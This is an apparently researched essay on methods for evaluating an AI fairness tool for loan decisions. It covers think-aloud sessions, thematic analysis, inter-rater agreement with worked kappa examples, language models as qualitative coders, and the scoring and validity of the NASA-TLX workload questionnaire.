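The questions made people about a quarter slower than in the classic sessions and led them to visit about a quarter more pages. The differences in tasks completed and problems found were small enough to be chance. Questioning produced more suggestions for improvement, but fewer than one per person. Alhadreti and Mayhew concluded that testers should follow the classic procedure, which was also the quickest to run and analyse. They had no silent group, so they could compare the procedures with each other but not with normal use.

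These results conflict with a 2010 experiment by Olmsted-Hawala and colleagues, which also compared the three procedures and did include a silent group. In that experiment, people who were asked questions completed more tasks correctly, liked the website better and were no slower. Alhadreti and Mayhew suggest that the results may differ because the earlier experiment used different testers for different groups and did not match the participants. The questions may also have differed. Ericsson and Simon warned that asking for a certain kind of information can hint at what matters in the task. For example, asking "Did you notice this column?" will help people who need the column but distract others.

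The experiments agree more on workload and how people approach a task than on whether they succeed. Both of the small experiments that measured workload found that it rose when people had to explain themselves. This matters for interpreting FairHIL's questionnaire, in which participants gave relatively high ratings for mental demand and effort. Nakao and colleagues attributed these ratings to the complex interface, but participants had also spent the hour commenting on each component. Without a silent group, the study can't separate the effort of using the tool from the effort of talking about it.

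Talking could also have made the tool look better. Ericsson and Simon cite a 1994 experiment in which students prompted to explain material to themselves remembered and understood it better than a control group. A loan officer who has to explain the arrows in a causal graph to a researcher may therefore understand the graph better than a colleague who uses it alone. Most of the evidence on reactivity comes from puzzles, websites and games, so the size of this effect for AI explanations is unknown.

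### Asking people what they would use

Nakao and colleagues asked participants, in the same instruction, to think aloud and to say whether and how they would use a component. Participants therefore had to predict their own behavior as well as report their current thoughts.

Some of the remarks they quote are close to what Ericsson and Simon had in mind. One data scientist, looking at a bar in the credit risk panel, wanted to click on part of it to see how many men and women it contained. Then the table of applications changed, and the participant said, "Ahh ok the dataset updates, cool, cool". The recording captures both the wish and the discovery in the order they happened. A designer can learn from this that people expect the bar to be clickable and may not realise at first that it is.

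To answer "Would you use this?", a loan officer has to picture a finished version of FairHIL on an ordinary working day and guess whether there would be time to open it, whether it would change any decisions and whether the bank would want it to. None of this is in short-term memory while the officer looks at the screen. Ericsson and Simon called such questions "probing for hypothetical states". One of their examples was an experiment in which people had to say how they would solve a problem if they met it again. In their classification, it is unclear how such answers relate to anything a person thought during the task. An officer could, for example, answer from a general belief that a responsible bank ought to check for bias.

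Several of the favourable counts from the FairHIL sessions are forecasts of this kind. For example, almost everyone said they would use the feature combinations. This is reasonable evidence that the idea appealed to them and that they could imagine a purpose for it, but only weak evidence that they would use it in their daily work, especially since the researchers asked about every component in turn. Ericsson and Simon considered a spontaneous remark better evidence than a "yes" to a direct question, because people can say "yes" without recalling what they thought.

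Researchers could get closer to an answer by giving loan officers applications to check without mentioning the components, then recording which components they opened. They could also ask about specific past events, using the critical incident technique that Ericsson and Simon pointed to. Its inventor, John Flanagan, asked pilots returning from combat to recall an occasion when they had felt badly disoriented and describe what they had seen, heard or felt. A loan officer could similarly describe the last decision that seemed unfair and what they checked at the time. The answers would show whether loan officers already look for the kind of information FairHIL offers, though they would not prove that the officers would use it.

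### What experts leave unsaid

Thinking aloud may also reveal less of what professionals do, because much of their skill may be tacit, meaning that they use it without being able to put it into words. According to Ericsson and Simon's theory, the steps of a task become automatic with practice and no longer pass through short-term memory. People then do the task much faster but can no longer report the steps. Recognition, which can take as little as a twentieth of a second, also leaves no intermediate steps to report. A loan officer who has read thousands of applications may see at once that one looks odd, and report only that it looks odd.

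The researcher can ask what looked odd, and the officer will probably give a reason, but it may be wrong. Ericsson and Simon cite Nisbett and Wilson (1977), who asked people to explain their own behaviour after the event and found them no better than outside observers at identifying what had influenced them. This is a serious weakness in a fairness study, because if an applicant's nationality affects an officer's first impression without the officer noticing, the officer cannot mention it when thinking aloud.

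Ericsson and Simon later argued that the gap is smaller than it seems. In their 1998 article, they report that experts who think aloud do voice plans, evaluations and chains of reasoning, and that these contribute to their superior performance. In the best-known example, Adriaan de Groot showed strong chess players positions from games they did not know and had them think aloud while choosing the next move. Other researchers have given doctors written descriptions of patients to diagnose. Unfamiliar but realistic cases make experts reason, so a loan officer deciding a difficult application would probably talk at some length about income, debts and instalments.

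They also accepted that the record is often incomplete. Their remedy is task analysis, in which researchers work out in advance which facts and methods could lead to an answer, then compare what people say with these possibilities. For loan decisions, researchers could add a test that does not depend on speech, giving officers pairs of applications that differ only in citizenship and checking whether the decisions differ. If they do, and no officer has mentioned citizenship, the recordings are missing a factor that affected the decisions.

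Tacit skill is less of a problem for think-aloud sessions when they test whether people can use a new tool. The loan officers were experts in lending but beginners with FairHIL, so they had no automatic habits in using it and had to work out consciously what its labels meant. This may be why the sessions worked well for exposing misunderstandings of "target" and "sensitive feature".

### A pretest that changed an experiment

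A recent study of AI-assisted fact-checking shows how a few sessions can help researchers find faults in a design. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) examines how different explanations affect people's reliance on an AI system. The system labelled a claim true or false, reported its certainty and, in most conditions, explained its verdict or its uncertainty. Participants could also open two documents that the system had used to reach its answer.

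Before running the experiment, the team tried it out on five people in think-aloud sessions of about an hour. Each participant judged whether six claims were true or false, with no time limit. Two claims came with each type of explanation, and two came with only the system's answer and certainty score.

After three sessions, the researchers noticed that people often concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI's answers and explanations. The task allowed this because anyone with enough time could read the documents and reach a verdict alone. If the team had gone ahead with this task, it might have compared explanations that many participants had barely read, found no difference in their effects, and concluded that the explanations were equally good.

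The researchers replaced the choice between "true" and "false" with a choice between using the AI's prediction and doing more research, so that participants had to judge the system as well as the claim. They also set a limit of five minutes per claim, after which the documents and explanations disappeared. In two further sessions, participants paid more attention to the AI.

The sessions also led to smaller changes. The team replaced claims that participants found too vague, too familiar or too hard to understand. Participants often wanted to know who had written the documents. The researchers kept the sources' names hidden to avoid swaying people, but added a note that all the evidence was reasonably reliable.

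The researchers could see what people read and hear what they were thinking about, so they did not have to rely on participants' forecasts or theories about their own behaviour. Once they noticed the pattern, they could trace it to the way they had set the task. Three people were enough for that, but two were too few to show how well the repair worked or which of the two changes was responsible. In the full experiment, with 208 people recruited online, 64% of participants still opened both documents for every claim, and participants reported using the evidence more often than anything else on the screen.

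## Thematic analysis of the recordings

Nakao and colleagues used thematic analysis on about 17 hours of recorded talk from the FairHIL evaluation. In this method, an analyst labels passages with codes and builds patterns of meaning, called themes, from the codes. Psychologists had long used it without agreeing on what it involved. *Using thematic analysis in psychology* (2006), a guide by the psychologists Braun and Clarke, became popular well beyond their field.

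### From recording to theme

Braun and Clarke divide the work into six phases, though analysts move back and forth between them. In the first phase, familiarisation, the analyst transcribes the recording, or checks someone else's transcript against it, and reads everything at least once before coding. The transcript should be verbatim and carefully punctuated, because "I hate it, you know. I do" does not mean quite the same as "I hate it. You know I do". Think-aloud transcripts also need notes on what was on the screen. When a data scientist using FairHIL said "here I can see the records", the remark made sense only because the table of applications had just changed.

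In the second phase, the analyst goes through every transcript and gives each passage that seems interesting a short label, called a code. A passage can have several codes or none. Braun and Clarke advise keeping some of the surrounding talk with each passage and coding remarks that contradict the main pattern as carefully as those that fit it.

Analysts can derive the codes from the transcripts (inductive coding) or start from a list or a theory (deductive coding). They can also stay close to people's words or look for the assumptions behind them. For example, one analyst could code the loan officer's remark that there was "nothing unusual" in the gap between Italians and foreigners as "citizens earn more", the reason the officer gave. Another could code it as "treats an income gap as a reason not to investigate", which the officer did not say but seems to have assumed.

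In the third phase, the analyst sorts the codes into possible themes, for instance by writing each code on a slip of paper and arranging the slips in piles. In the fourth, the analyst checks that the passages under each theme belong together and that the themes differ clearly from each other. The analyst then rereads the full transcripts to see whether the themes fit them and whether any passages were missed. Some themes merge or split, and others turn out to have too little data to support them.

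In the fifth phase, the analyst defines and names each theme. A theme needs more work if the analyst cannot describe it in a couple of sentences. In the sixth phase, the analyst writes up the analysis, which should make an argument about the research question and support it with quotations.

### One set of remarks, two analyses

Two careful analysts can develop different themes from the same recordings. The table shows how they might code three remarks from the FairHIL study, using codes invented for illustration.

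| Remark | First analyst's code | Second analyst's code |
|---|---|---|
| A loan officer says the causal graph shows that age matters more than gender or citizenship, as the officer already believed: "it's like a confirmation" | Graph makes a pattern clear | Checks the tool against experience |
| A data scientist says the descriptions of five fairness measures won't help them judge "if I am being discriminatory" | Measures lack instructions for use | Feels responsible for discrimination |
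| A data scientist asks, "How do we assess that two people are similar?" | No method for measuring similarity | Similarity is for people to decide |

The first analyst might build the theme "pictures make sense at once, but measures need instructions". Other parts of the transcripts support this theme too, since the data scientist who criticised the five measures also called the causal graph "a really interesting picture". The second analyst might build the theme "the tool leaves the judgement to people".

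Both analysts have read the remarks correctly, but they would recommend different changes. The first would add score ranges and worked examples to the fairness measures. The second might have users write down their expectations before opening the graph, and ask the bank to decide which applicants count as similar. Three remarks are too few to establish either theme, and both analysts would have to look for counterexamples. Participants who misread the graph would weaken the first theme, and participants who accepted whatever the tool showed would weaken the second.

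Braun and Clarke object to the common phrase "themes emerged from the data" because it hides the choices analysts make about what to notice and how to group it.

### Themes and topic headings

Nakao and colleagues list "Causal Graph" as one of the themes from their first workshop, covering comments on the graph's benefits, limitations and possible improvements. This is a topic heading, because it includes every remark about the graph, whether favourable or not. A theme would make a claim that some remarks could contradict, such as "Loan officers use the graph to confirm what they already believe".

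Braun and Clarke take an example of good themes from a study of how 75 men's feelings about their bodies affected what they wore. One theme was that men used clothes to conceal or reveal their bodies, whereas "clothing" would have been a topic. Some of the worst analyses Braun and Clarke had read simply presented the interview questions as themes. In a later interview, *A starting point for your journey, not a map*, Braun, Clarke and Hayfield discuss the difference between a theme and a "topic summary".

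Topic summaries are still useful to designers. The FairHIL team wanted to know what to change in each component, and they could learn this from a list of reactions to each one. But such a list separates related remarks. The data scientist's complaint about the measures and praise for the graph appear under different components in the FairHIL results, so a reader can easily miss the contrast.

### Three schools

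Thematic analysis has three schools. In the coding reliability school, researchers write a codebook that defines each code and gives examples of when to apply it. Two or more people then code the same passages independently, and the team calculates how well they agree. Researchers in the codebook school also use a codebook, often to divide the work or keep track of it, but they let the codes change as they go and don't have to calculate agreement. Braun and Clarke belong to the reflexive school, which has no fixed codebook. The analyst, who often works alone, develops the codes while reading and thinks critically about how their own background affects the interpretation.

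The schools disagree about agreement statistics because they disagree about what a code is. The coding reliability school treats coding as measurement, so if two trained people code the same passage differently, either the codebook is unclear or one of them has made a mistake. Reflexive analysts "reject the notion that coding can ever be accurate" (Braun and Clarke, quoted in a blog post by Glessmer, 2026). They expect a former loan officer and a computer scientist to notice different things in a transcript. Making the two agree could remove the less obvious readings, which may be the most valuable.

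Each position is reasonable for a different kind of claim. If a paper reports how many participants misunderstood "target", readers need to know that another coder would have reached about the same number. If it proposes a new explanation of why people distrust fairness measures, readers need to see the evidence and reasoning, and an agreement statistic adds little. The FairHIL study contains both kinds of claim. Nakao and colleagues cite a guide that Braun and Clarke co-wrote, but their analysis is closer to the codebook school because it arranges results by component and reports many counts.

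### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of passages that two coders label the same way, but this share can be high by chance. Third Bit's *Coding Schemes and Inter-Rater Reliability* gives an extreme example in which two coders agree 100% of the time because they label every item "bug fix", which they could have done without reading anything.

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. If *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance, then

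κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Kappa is 1 when the coders agree on everything and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce. Suppose two coders decide whether the code "checks the tool against experience" applies to each of 100 passages:

| | Second coder applies it | Second coder does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First coder applies it** | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| **First coder does not** | 5 | 70 | 75 |
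| **Total** | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 20 + 70 = 90 of the 100 passages, so observed agreement, *pₒ*, is 0.90. Each coder applies the code to a quarter of the passages. If they did this at random, both would apply it to 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 of the passages and neither would apply it to 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625, so chance agreement is 0.0625 + 0.5625 = 0.625. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.275 / 0.375, or about 0.73, which means the coders achieved about 73% of the possible agreement beyond chance.

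Kappa falls sharply when a code is rare. Suppose both coders apply the code to only 2 passages, neither applies it to 88, and each again applies it alone to 5. Observed agreement is still 0.90, but chance agreement rises to about 0.87 and kappa drops to 0.23. The drop reflects weaker agreement about where the code applies, since the coders agreed on 20 of the 30 passages that either had marked in the first case and on only 2 of 12 in the second.

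The threshold for a good kappa is a matter of convention. In a widely cited 1977 scale, Landis and Koch called values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but they described their divisions as "clearly arbitrary". Krippendorff, who devised a similar statistic called alpha, set the customary standard at 0.80 and allowed only tentative conclusions down to 0.667. Alpha for the 100 passages is also about 0.73, so the agreement is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale but supports only tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's standard.

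A high kappa also does not mean that the coding is right or useful. Two coders who both helped build a tool may interpret "it's like a confirmation" as praise, when the officer may only have found a reason to keep an old belief. A code such as "mentions the causal graph" would produce almost perfect agreement, but coders would learn almost nothing from it. Kappa measures how consistently people applied the codes, not whether the themes built from those codes make sense.

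### What researchers usually report

Few qualitative papers on human-computer interaction report agreement statistics. In *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research*, McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte (2019) examined 251 qualitative papers published at two of the field's main conferences between 2016 and 2018. About one in eight (32) reported such a statistic, and six of those gave just a percentage. Of the 65 papers that named thematic analysis, four reported an agreement statistic.

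Informal agreement was much more common than agreement statistics. In 139 papers, researchers described how they reached it, such as by meeting weekly to discuss the codes. But 130 papers did not report how many people analysed the data. In 85 papers, there was no agreement statistic, number of coders or description of how the team reached agreement, so readers cannot tell whether one person made every decision.

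McDonald and colleagues recommend reporting kappa when several people divide up the material, when coders apply a list of codes fixed in advance, or when the findings depend on counts. They advise against it when codes are only a step towards themes, when one researcher has unique knowledge of the setting, or when the coding is too simple to need a check. Following their own advice, two of them both judged which of 70 papers to include, reached a kappa of 0.85, and then divided the remaining papers between them. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026), Verheyden and colleagues used a similar procedure to score the written answers in a test of how well people understood a fairness tool. Two researchers scored 10% of the answers, and one scored the rest.

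McDonald and Seberger (2026), in *Performing Rigor*, analysed 919 publications that cite the 2019 paper and found that researchers repeatedly commit to interpretation while holding expectations about coding and agreement that come from measurement. They also warn that reflexivity can become a formality, in which researchers state who they are without showing how they reached their interpretation.

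### What a count of mentions means

Seven of the nine data scientists in the FairHIL sessions mentioned that it was useful to see how much each feature had counted in a single application. The researchers brought up feature weights in conversation, so each participant may have heard a slightly different question. The count is therefore not equivalent to a survey result of 78%, because in a survey everyone answers the same question and can say no.

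The count therefore includes only people who voiced an opinion, and more may have held it. Comparing groups is riskier still. Five of the eight loan officers and seven of the nine data scientists made the same point about feature weights, but the difference could arise because the data scientists talked more about the model. Counts of people who said they would use a component are a little easier to interpret because the researchers encouraged everyone to say whether they would, although those answers are predictions about future use.

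The coder's decisions also affect the count. If a data scientist looks at the weights and says "interesting", one coder may count this as finding them useful and another may not. In a group of nine, one such decision changes the result from 78% to 67%. McDonald and colleagues therefore see a strong case for an agreement statistic when findings depend on counts. Nakao and colleagues did not report one in their draft.

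Researchers can also count, for example, how many people raised a point or how many times it was raised. Braun and Clarke say there is "no right or wrong method", provided that the analyst is consistent. They also caution against treating frequency as importance. In a study of how 26 television talk shows portrayed lesbian and gay parents, Clarke identified six key themes, which appeared in between 2 and 22 of the shows. In a study of a fairness tool, one loan officer's comment that an arrow in the causal graph points the wrong way may matter more than comments from eight others that they like the graph's colours.

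### What readers need in order to check a theme

To judge a theme, readers need to know who coded the recordings, how many coders there were, and whether they had helped build the tool. Readers also need to see the questions the researcher asked, since a theme may only reflect those questions. The paper should explain whether the codes came from the transcripts or from a list made beforehand, give a few examples, and describe how the analysts handled disagreements. If it reports how many people mentioned something, it should also state what qualified as a mention and how many people had the chance to make one.

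Quotations should come with participant labels, so that readers can see whether a theme comes from many participants or just one. Nakao and colleagues label theirs. In the draft's account of the evaluation, seven quotations come from six of the 17 participants (three loan officers and three data scientists), and only one is critical. That may reflect the sessions accurately, but readers cannot check because the draft has no codebook and does not give the number of coders.

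Published transcripts would allow a fuller check, though banks and their staff will often refuse permission. The few checks researchers have made suggest that publishing transcripts would be worthwhile. In *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence*, Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues (2025) compared five published health studies with their public datasets. On average, 79% of the papers' quotations were correct word for word, and 15% had no match in the data. Some of the unmatched quotations may have been genuine, since one team had released only 15 of its 54 interviews.

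### Language models as coders

Coding is slow, and researchers have begun to use large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, to do it. *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026) cites a researcher who cut the time for inductive coding of interviews by 81%, with 80% accuracy. Results depend heavily on the task and on the instructions given to the model.

Models do best when they apply codes people have already defined. In *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 score 60 interviews with mathematics teachers on four themes, from 0 for no evidence to 2 for explicit evidence. They compared its scores with those two experts had agreed on. They tested a first draft of the instructions and a version they had refined on separate interviews. All the instructions included examples.

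| Instructions | Agreement | Kappa | Interviews with all four scores right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 0.69 | 0.43 | 28% |
| First draft, with reasoning steps | 0.63 | 0.36 | 27% |
| Refined | 0.76 | 0.49 | 33% |
| Refined, with reasoning steps | 0.80 | 0.60 | 47% |
| Refined, with reasoning steps and a vote over ten runs | 0.81 | 0.61 | 45% |

Asking the model to reason step by step helped only once the instructions were good, and even then the model got at least one score wrong in more than half the interviews. When nearly every interview gets the same score, kappa can be low despite high agreement. On one such theme, refined instructions without reasoning steps gave an agreement of 0.93 but a kappa of only 0.20, because chance agreement was already about 0.91. A vote over ten runs raised agreement to 0.97 and kappa to 0.49, though this reflected a change in only about two interviews.

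Kim and Mitchell (2026), in *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus*, had pairs of AI coders work as a human team would, independently coding material from education, law, sociology and medicine and then debating their disagreements. Accuracy was higher with shorter codebooks. It was also higher when the debates were intense and unresolved, so a quick consensus between models is a poor sign of quality. The AI coders acknowledged each other's views and proposed alternatives, but they were worse than human coders at asking questions to clear up uncertainty and drawing on personal experience.

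Building themes is harder for models than applying codes. *Co-Creating Neurorehabilitation Technology Alongside Lived Experience Experts* (2026) cites a test on healthcare focus groups in which ChatGPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet were no worse than human analysts at deductive coding but more variable at inductive analysis, which required them to interpret tone and context. *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (2026) cites earlier comparisons in which human and AI themes agreed about 80% of the time, with weaker results for themes that depended on culture or interpretation. In *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026), an AI system gave each passage more codes than a human analyst did (2.33 against 1.85 on average), but the human divided the material into more, smaller themes. An AI analysis of the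 FairHIL sessions might likewise produce a broad theme such as "users want transparency", which is true but too general to help a designer much.

The worst results come from asking for a whole analysis at once. In September 2024, Jowsey and colleagues gave Microsoft's Copilot the five health datasets and a single prompt asking for four to eight themes, with quotations, in 800 words. Copilot answered in about one to two minutes. On average, 58% of its quotations had no match in the data, and it took most of its material from the first two or three pages of datasets that sometimes ran to more than 150. *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025) criticises the test as poorly designed. A single prompt does skip the repeated reading and revision that Braun and Clarke consider essential, and two of the human teams had done a different kind of thematic analysis, which the prompt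 did not request. Newer models may also do better. Still, the invented quotations are a reason to check every quotation against the transcript.

The neurorehabilitation team was more cautious. They removed identifying details from their transcripts and had a model extract information with supporting quotations, but did not ask it for themes. For two of their five groups, they compared the model's output with a separate human analysis and found that the two largely overlapped.

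### The reflexive objection

Many reflexive analysts would object to using generative AI even if it were more accurate. In the open letter *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research*, Jowsey, Braun and colleagues (2025) argue, on behalf of 419 researchers from 32 countries, that reflexive analysis requires a person who can reflect on their own position. For example, a loan officer's remark about foreign applicants may make an analyst uncomfortable, and by asking why, the analyst may discover that they share an assumption with the officer. A model can write about such discomfort, but in the signatories' view it has no position from which to interpret the remark. They also object on grounds of social and environmental justice.

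Other qualitative researchers think the letter goes too far. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Positions*, argue that rejecting the technology entirely could isolate qualitative research and stop its methods from developing. Greenhalgh, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares the signatories' main concerns but not their conclusion, and distinguishes AI-led analysis from human-led analysis that uses AI.

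Researchers can end up leading an AI-assisted analysis less than they planned to. *DeTAILS* (2025) reports that researchers who tried its AI tool for thematic analysis often reflected on whether the AI was right instead of questioning their own assumptions. One way to reduce this risk is for people to build the themes first and use a model only for narrower checks. For the FairHIL sessions, a model could search all 17 transcripts for remarks about feature weights, including unfavourable ones, and a researcher could compare the results with the original count.

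## Workload and usefulness questionnaires

Like the FairHIL sessions, many studies of explanation and fairness tools end with questionnaires on usefulness and workload. These take only a few minutes and give researchers numbers to report alongside their themes. The workload questionnaire is usually the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). *Synthetic TLX* (Kuo, Morris and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 522 papers that used it between 2006 and 2024 at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. In 2024, nearly one in ten CHI papers used it.

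### Where NASA-TLX came from

Sandra Hart of NASA's Ames Research Center and Lowell Staveland of San Jose State University developed the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) in the 1980s, when researchers wanted to know how hard pilots were working in increasingly automated aircraft. Their 1988 paper, *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, defines workload as the burden on a person of reaching a particular level of performance. By this definition, the same task can be a heavier load for a beginner than for an expert.

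The simplest way to measure workload is to ask people how high it was, but some think of time pressure, others of effort and others of how badly things went. Hart and Staveland therefore wanted to ask about each component separately and combine the answers.

The researchers began with 19 possible components and asked people in many occupations which ones amounted to workload. More than 60% of respondents said yes to at least 14, so opinion alone could not produce a short list. The researchers then analysed 16 experiments in which 247 people rated nine components and their overall workload. The tasks ranged from memory tests to simulated flights. Before the experiments, participants had picked time pressure as the most important component. In the ratings, task difficulty and mental effort were more closely related to overall workload, though many of the experiments had not deliberately varied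 time pressure.

Hart and Staveland dropped stress, fatigue and type of activity, split task difficulty into mental and physical demand, and merged mental and physical effort into one scale, a decision they called arbitrary. Six scales remained:

| Scale | What it asks | Ends of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking, remembering and searching the task required | Low to high |
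| Physical demand | How much physical activity it required | Low to high |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure the person felt | Low to high |
| Performance | How successful the person thinks they were | Good to poor |
| Effort | How hard the person had to work to perform that well | Low to high |
| Frustration | How irritated, discouraged or stressed the person felt | Low to high |

People answer each scale by marking a line that usually has 21 ticks, and researchers convert the mark to a score from 0 to 100. The performance scale runs from good to poor because Hart and Staveland expected people to perform better when their workload was lower.

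### Weighted and raw scores

In the original procedure, people also say which scales mattered most for the task. They see the scales two at a time, in all 15 possible pairs, and pick the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. The number of times they pick a scale is its weight, from 0 to 5, and the six weights always add up to 15. If *rᵢ* is the rating on scale *i* and *wᵢ* is its weight, then

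weighted TLX = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆) / 15

Many researchers skip the comparisons and take a plain average, called raw TLX:

raw TLX = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₆) / 6

The choice can change the result considerably, as one participant in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* shows. The researchers, who included Nakao and Stumpf from the FairHIL team, asked 18 members of the public without AI training to design their own tests of whether a credit-rating model was fair. In sessions of about 95 minutes, participants described what fairness meant to them, learned about eight existing measures, and turned their ideas into criteria a computer could check. A prototype let them use an existing measure, combine several, write a new formula, or set rules for how the model should treat each feature. When the prototype could not handle an idea, a researcher programmed it on the spot.

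The participants created 47 criteria, of which only 15 simply applied an existing measure. Another 18 concerned how the model reached its decisions, such as a rule that it must not use gender. Participant P12, a 33-year-old who worked in education, wanted the model to consider people's ability to repay and to ignore their gender, the loan's purpose and whether they had a telephone.

Participants then filled in NASA-TLX without the paired comparisons, on scales that the study describes as running from 0 to 21. The table shows P12's ratings, with weights invented for illustration:

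| Scale | P12's rating | Illustrative weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 20 | 5 | 100 |
| Effort | 21 | 4 | 84 |
| Temporal demand | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Performance | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Frustration | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Physical demand | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **49** | **15** | **190** |

P12's raw score is 49 / 6 = 8.17, well below the middle of the scale, but these weights would raise it to 190 / 15 = 12.67, well above the middle. P12 gave the highest ratings of all 18 participants for both mental demand and effort, yet six others had higher raw scores. The raw average gives physical demand a sixth of the weight even when people are sitting at a computer, so purely mental strain can never bring the score near the maximum.

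*Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025) points out that no scale can count for more than a third of the weighted score, since the highest weight is 5 out of 15. Even if mental demand and effort had been the only sources of P12's workload, the other four scales would have received 6 of the 15 points, because the procedure makes participants choose one scale from every pair.

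Researchers dropped the weights mainly because they take time to collect and seemed to add little. In Hart and Staveland's early experiments, weighted scores varied about 20% less between people than single ratings of overall workload. A plain average achieved part of this reduction, and Babaei and colleagues cite a later analysis that credits the improvement to averaging rather than to the weights. Twenty years after the questionnaire appeared, Hart reviewed 29 studies that compared the weighted and raw scores and concluded that researchers could apparently use either. Some of the studies found the raw score more sensitive, some found it less sensitive, and some found the two equally sensitive.

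Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025), in *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, argue for bringing the weights back because they record where people think their workload came from. In their online study, people read a chart, rated the workload with NASA-TLX, and then used NASA-TLX again to rate the workload of filling it in. Among the seven people who completed the full version, the average score for the chart task was 65 out of 100 with weights and 52 without. The full version took a median of 156 seconds, against 81 for the raw version, and people found it more frustrating (70 against 40). Only 20 people finished the study, so these figures are rough, but they confirm that the two scores can differ substantially in a real study.

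### Whether six ratings can make one score

Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023), in *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index*, object to both formulas. Their argument depends on whether the ratings are ordinal or interval numbers. Ordinal numbers give only an order, like places in a race, where the gap between first and second may differ from the gap between second and third. Interval numbers have equal steps, like degrees of temperature. Averaging makes sense for interval numbers but not, in general, for ordinal ones.

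Bolton and colleagues found that researchers can usually treat the ratings on each scale as interval data when analysing a group, but only as ordinal data for an individual. They also concluded that neither way of combining the six scales is mathematically meaningful, and recommended analysing each scale separately. In P12's score, for example, the raw formula treats a 20 for mental demand and a 1 for frustration as equivalent to 10.5 for both, but nothing in the questionnaire establishes that a step of frustration represents as much workload as a step of mental demand.

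Babaei and colleagues cite evidence that even a single workload score follows an S-shaped curve as workload rises, so the same increase in workload can change the score more in some parts of the scale than in others. A score of 80 therefore may not mean a third more workload than a score of 60.

Babaei and colleagues advise calculating the overall score when measuring workload. Hart and Staveland selected the scales because together they predicted people's ratings of overall workload, so in this view a single scale, such as mental demand, cannot represent overall workload. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo add that testing six scales separately makes it more likely that at least one will show a difference by chance, which researchers must correct for.

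A researcher cannot follow both sets of advice, but a small study can avoid much of the problem by publishing every rating, as the team that studied P12 did. Readers can then calculate either score and see differences that an average hides. For example, the group's mean was 7.00 out of 21, but seven people rated mental demand at 15 or higher.

### How researchers use the questionnaire

The same task can produce different scores depending on how researchers present the scales, so readers need to know which version a study used. Many papers do not say. Babaei and colleagues found 270 CHI papers from 2011 to 2020 that measured workload, and all but two used NASA-TLX. They examined a random sample of 75 papers from their search more closely:

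| Practice | Papers (of 75) |
|---|---|
| Stated that they used the raw score | 14 |
| Stated that they used the weighted score | 2 |
| Described changes to the scales, such as using seven points | 14 |
| Compared the scales separately without an overall score | 20 |
| Used only some of the six scales to compare workload | 6 |
| Said whether participants answered on paper or on a screen | 5 |

The papers used 22 different terms for what NASA-TLX measured, including "task difficulty" and "cognitive load". Cognitive load is a concept from educational psychology with its own theory and questionnaires. Some papers included NASA-TLX in a usability test without having a research question about workload.

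How the scales are presented affects the ratings. Hart and Staveland found that people gave ratings about 7 points higher out of 100 on a computer than on paper, although the pattern across tasks was nearly identical. *Design Matters* (2025), a conference paper on how the scales look and how researchers round the answers, warns that inconsistent practices may bias results. In *Tipping the Scales*, a doctoral dissertation on the same questions, Taylor (2026) found that the response format and rounding significantly changed the distribution of ratings. The format could also affect which differences in an experiment appeared significant.

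Taylor also found that the reversed performance scale confuses people and leads to wrong answers. Hart and Staveland had noticed this risk, since people tend to expect a high number to mean good performance. Two of the 18 people in the credit-rating study rated their performance 17, which is a poor rating on this scale. They may have thought they had done badly, or they may have thought they had done well and misread the scale. If one of them had meant 4 instead of 17, that person's raw score would be about two points lower.

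That study describes its scales as running from 0 to 21, which gives 22 points, one more than the standard form. None of the 108 ratings was 0, while 23 were 1, so the lowest possible answer may have been 1. Converted to a scale of 0 to 100, the group's mean would be 33 if the original scale started at 0 and 30 if it started at 1. That difference would not change the study's conclusions, but it could matter to someone comparing scores across studies.

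The popularity of NASA-TLX is weak evidence of its quality. In *Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX* (2014), de Winter tracked how often writers mentioned different workload questionnaires over time. NASA-TLX came to be mentioned far more often than the others, but he found no sign that researchers had gradually improved it. He attributed its dominance to a Matthew effect, in which a well-known tool attracts further use because it is well known. A researcher may choose NASA-TLX because reviewers expect it, and the resulting paper gives others another reason to use it.

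### Whether scores rise with difficulty

If NASA-TLX measures workload, people should give higher ratings to harder tasks. Babaei and colleagues tested this with 98 people who typed sentences using only the space bar. Groups of letters lit up one after another, and participants pressed the bar when the group they wanted was lit. Each group stayed lit for one second in the easy version and half a second in the hard one. Each person used only one of the versions, and used it twice.

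People using the fast version needed about twice as many steps per letter (11.8 against 5.6), which Babaei and colleagues took as confirmation that it was harder. But the average raw TLX score was 48 for the fast version and 52 for the slow one, a difference small enough to be chance. Scores also correlated only weakly with typing speed (−0.23). They concluded that researchers should not use the questionnaire to predict performance, and that finding no difference in scores does not show that two designs impose the same workload.

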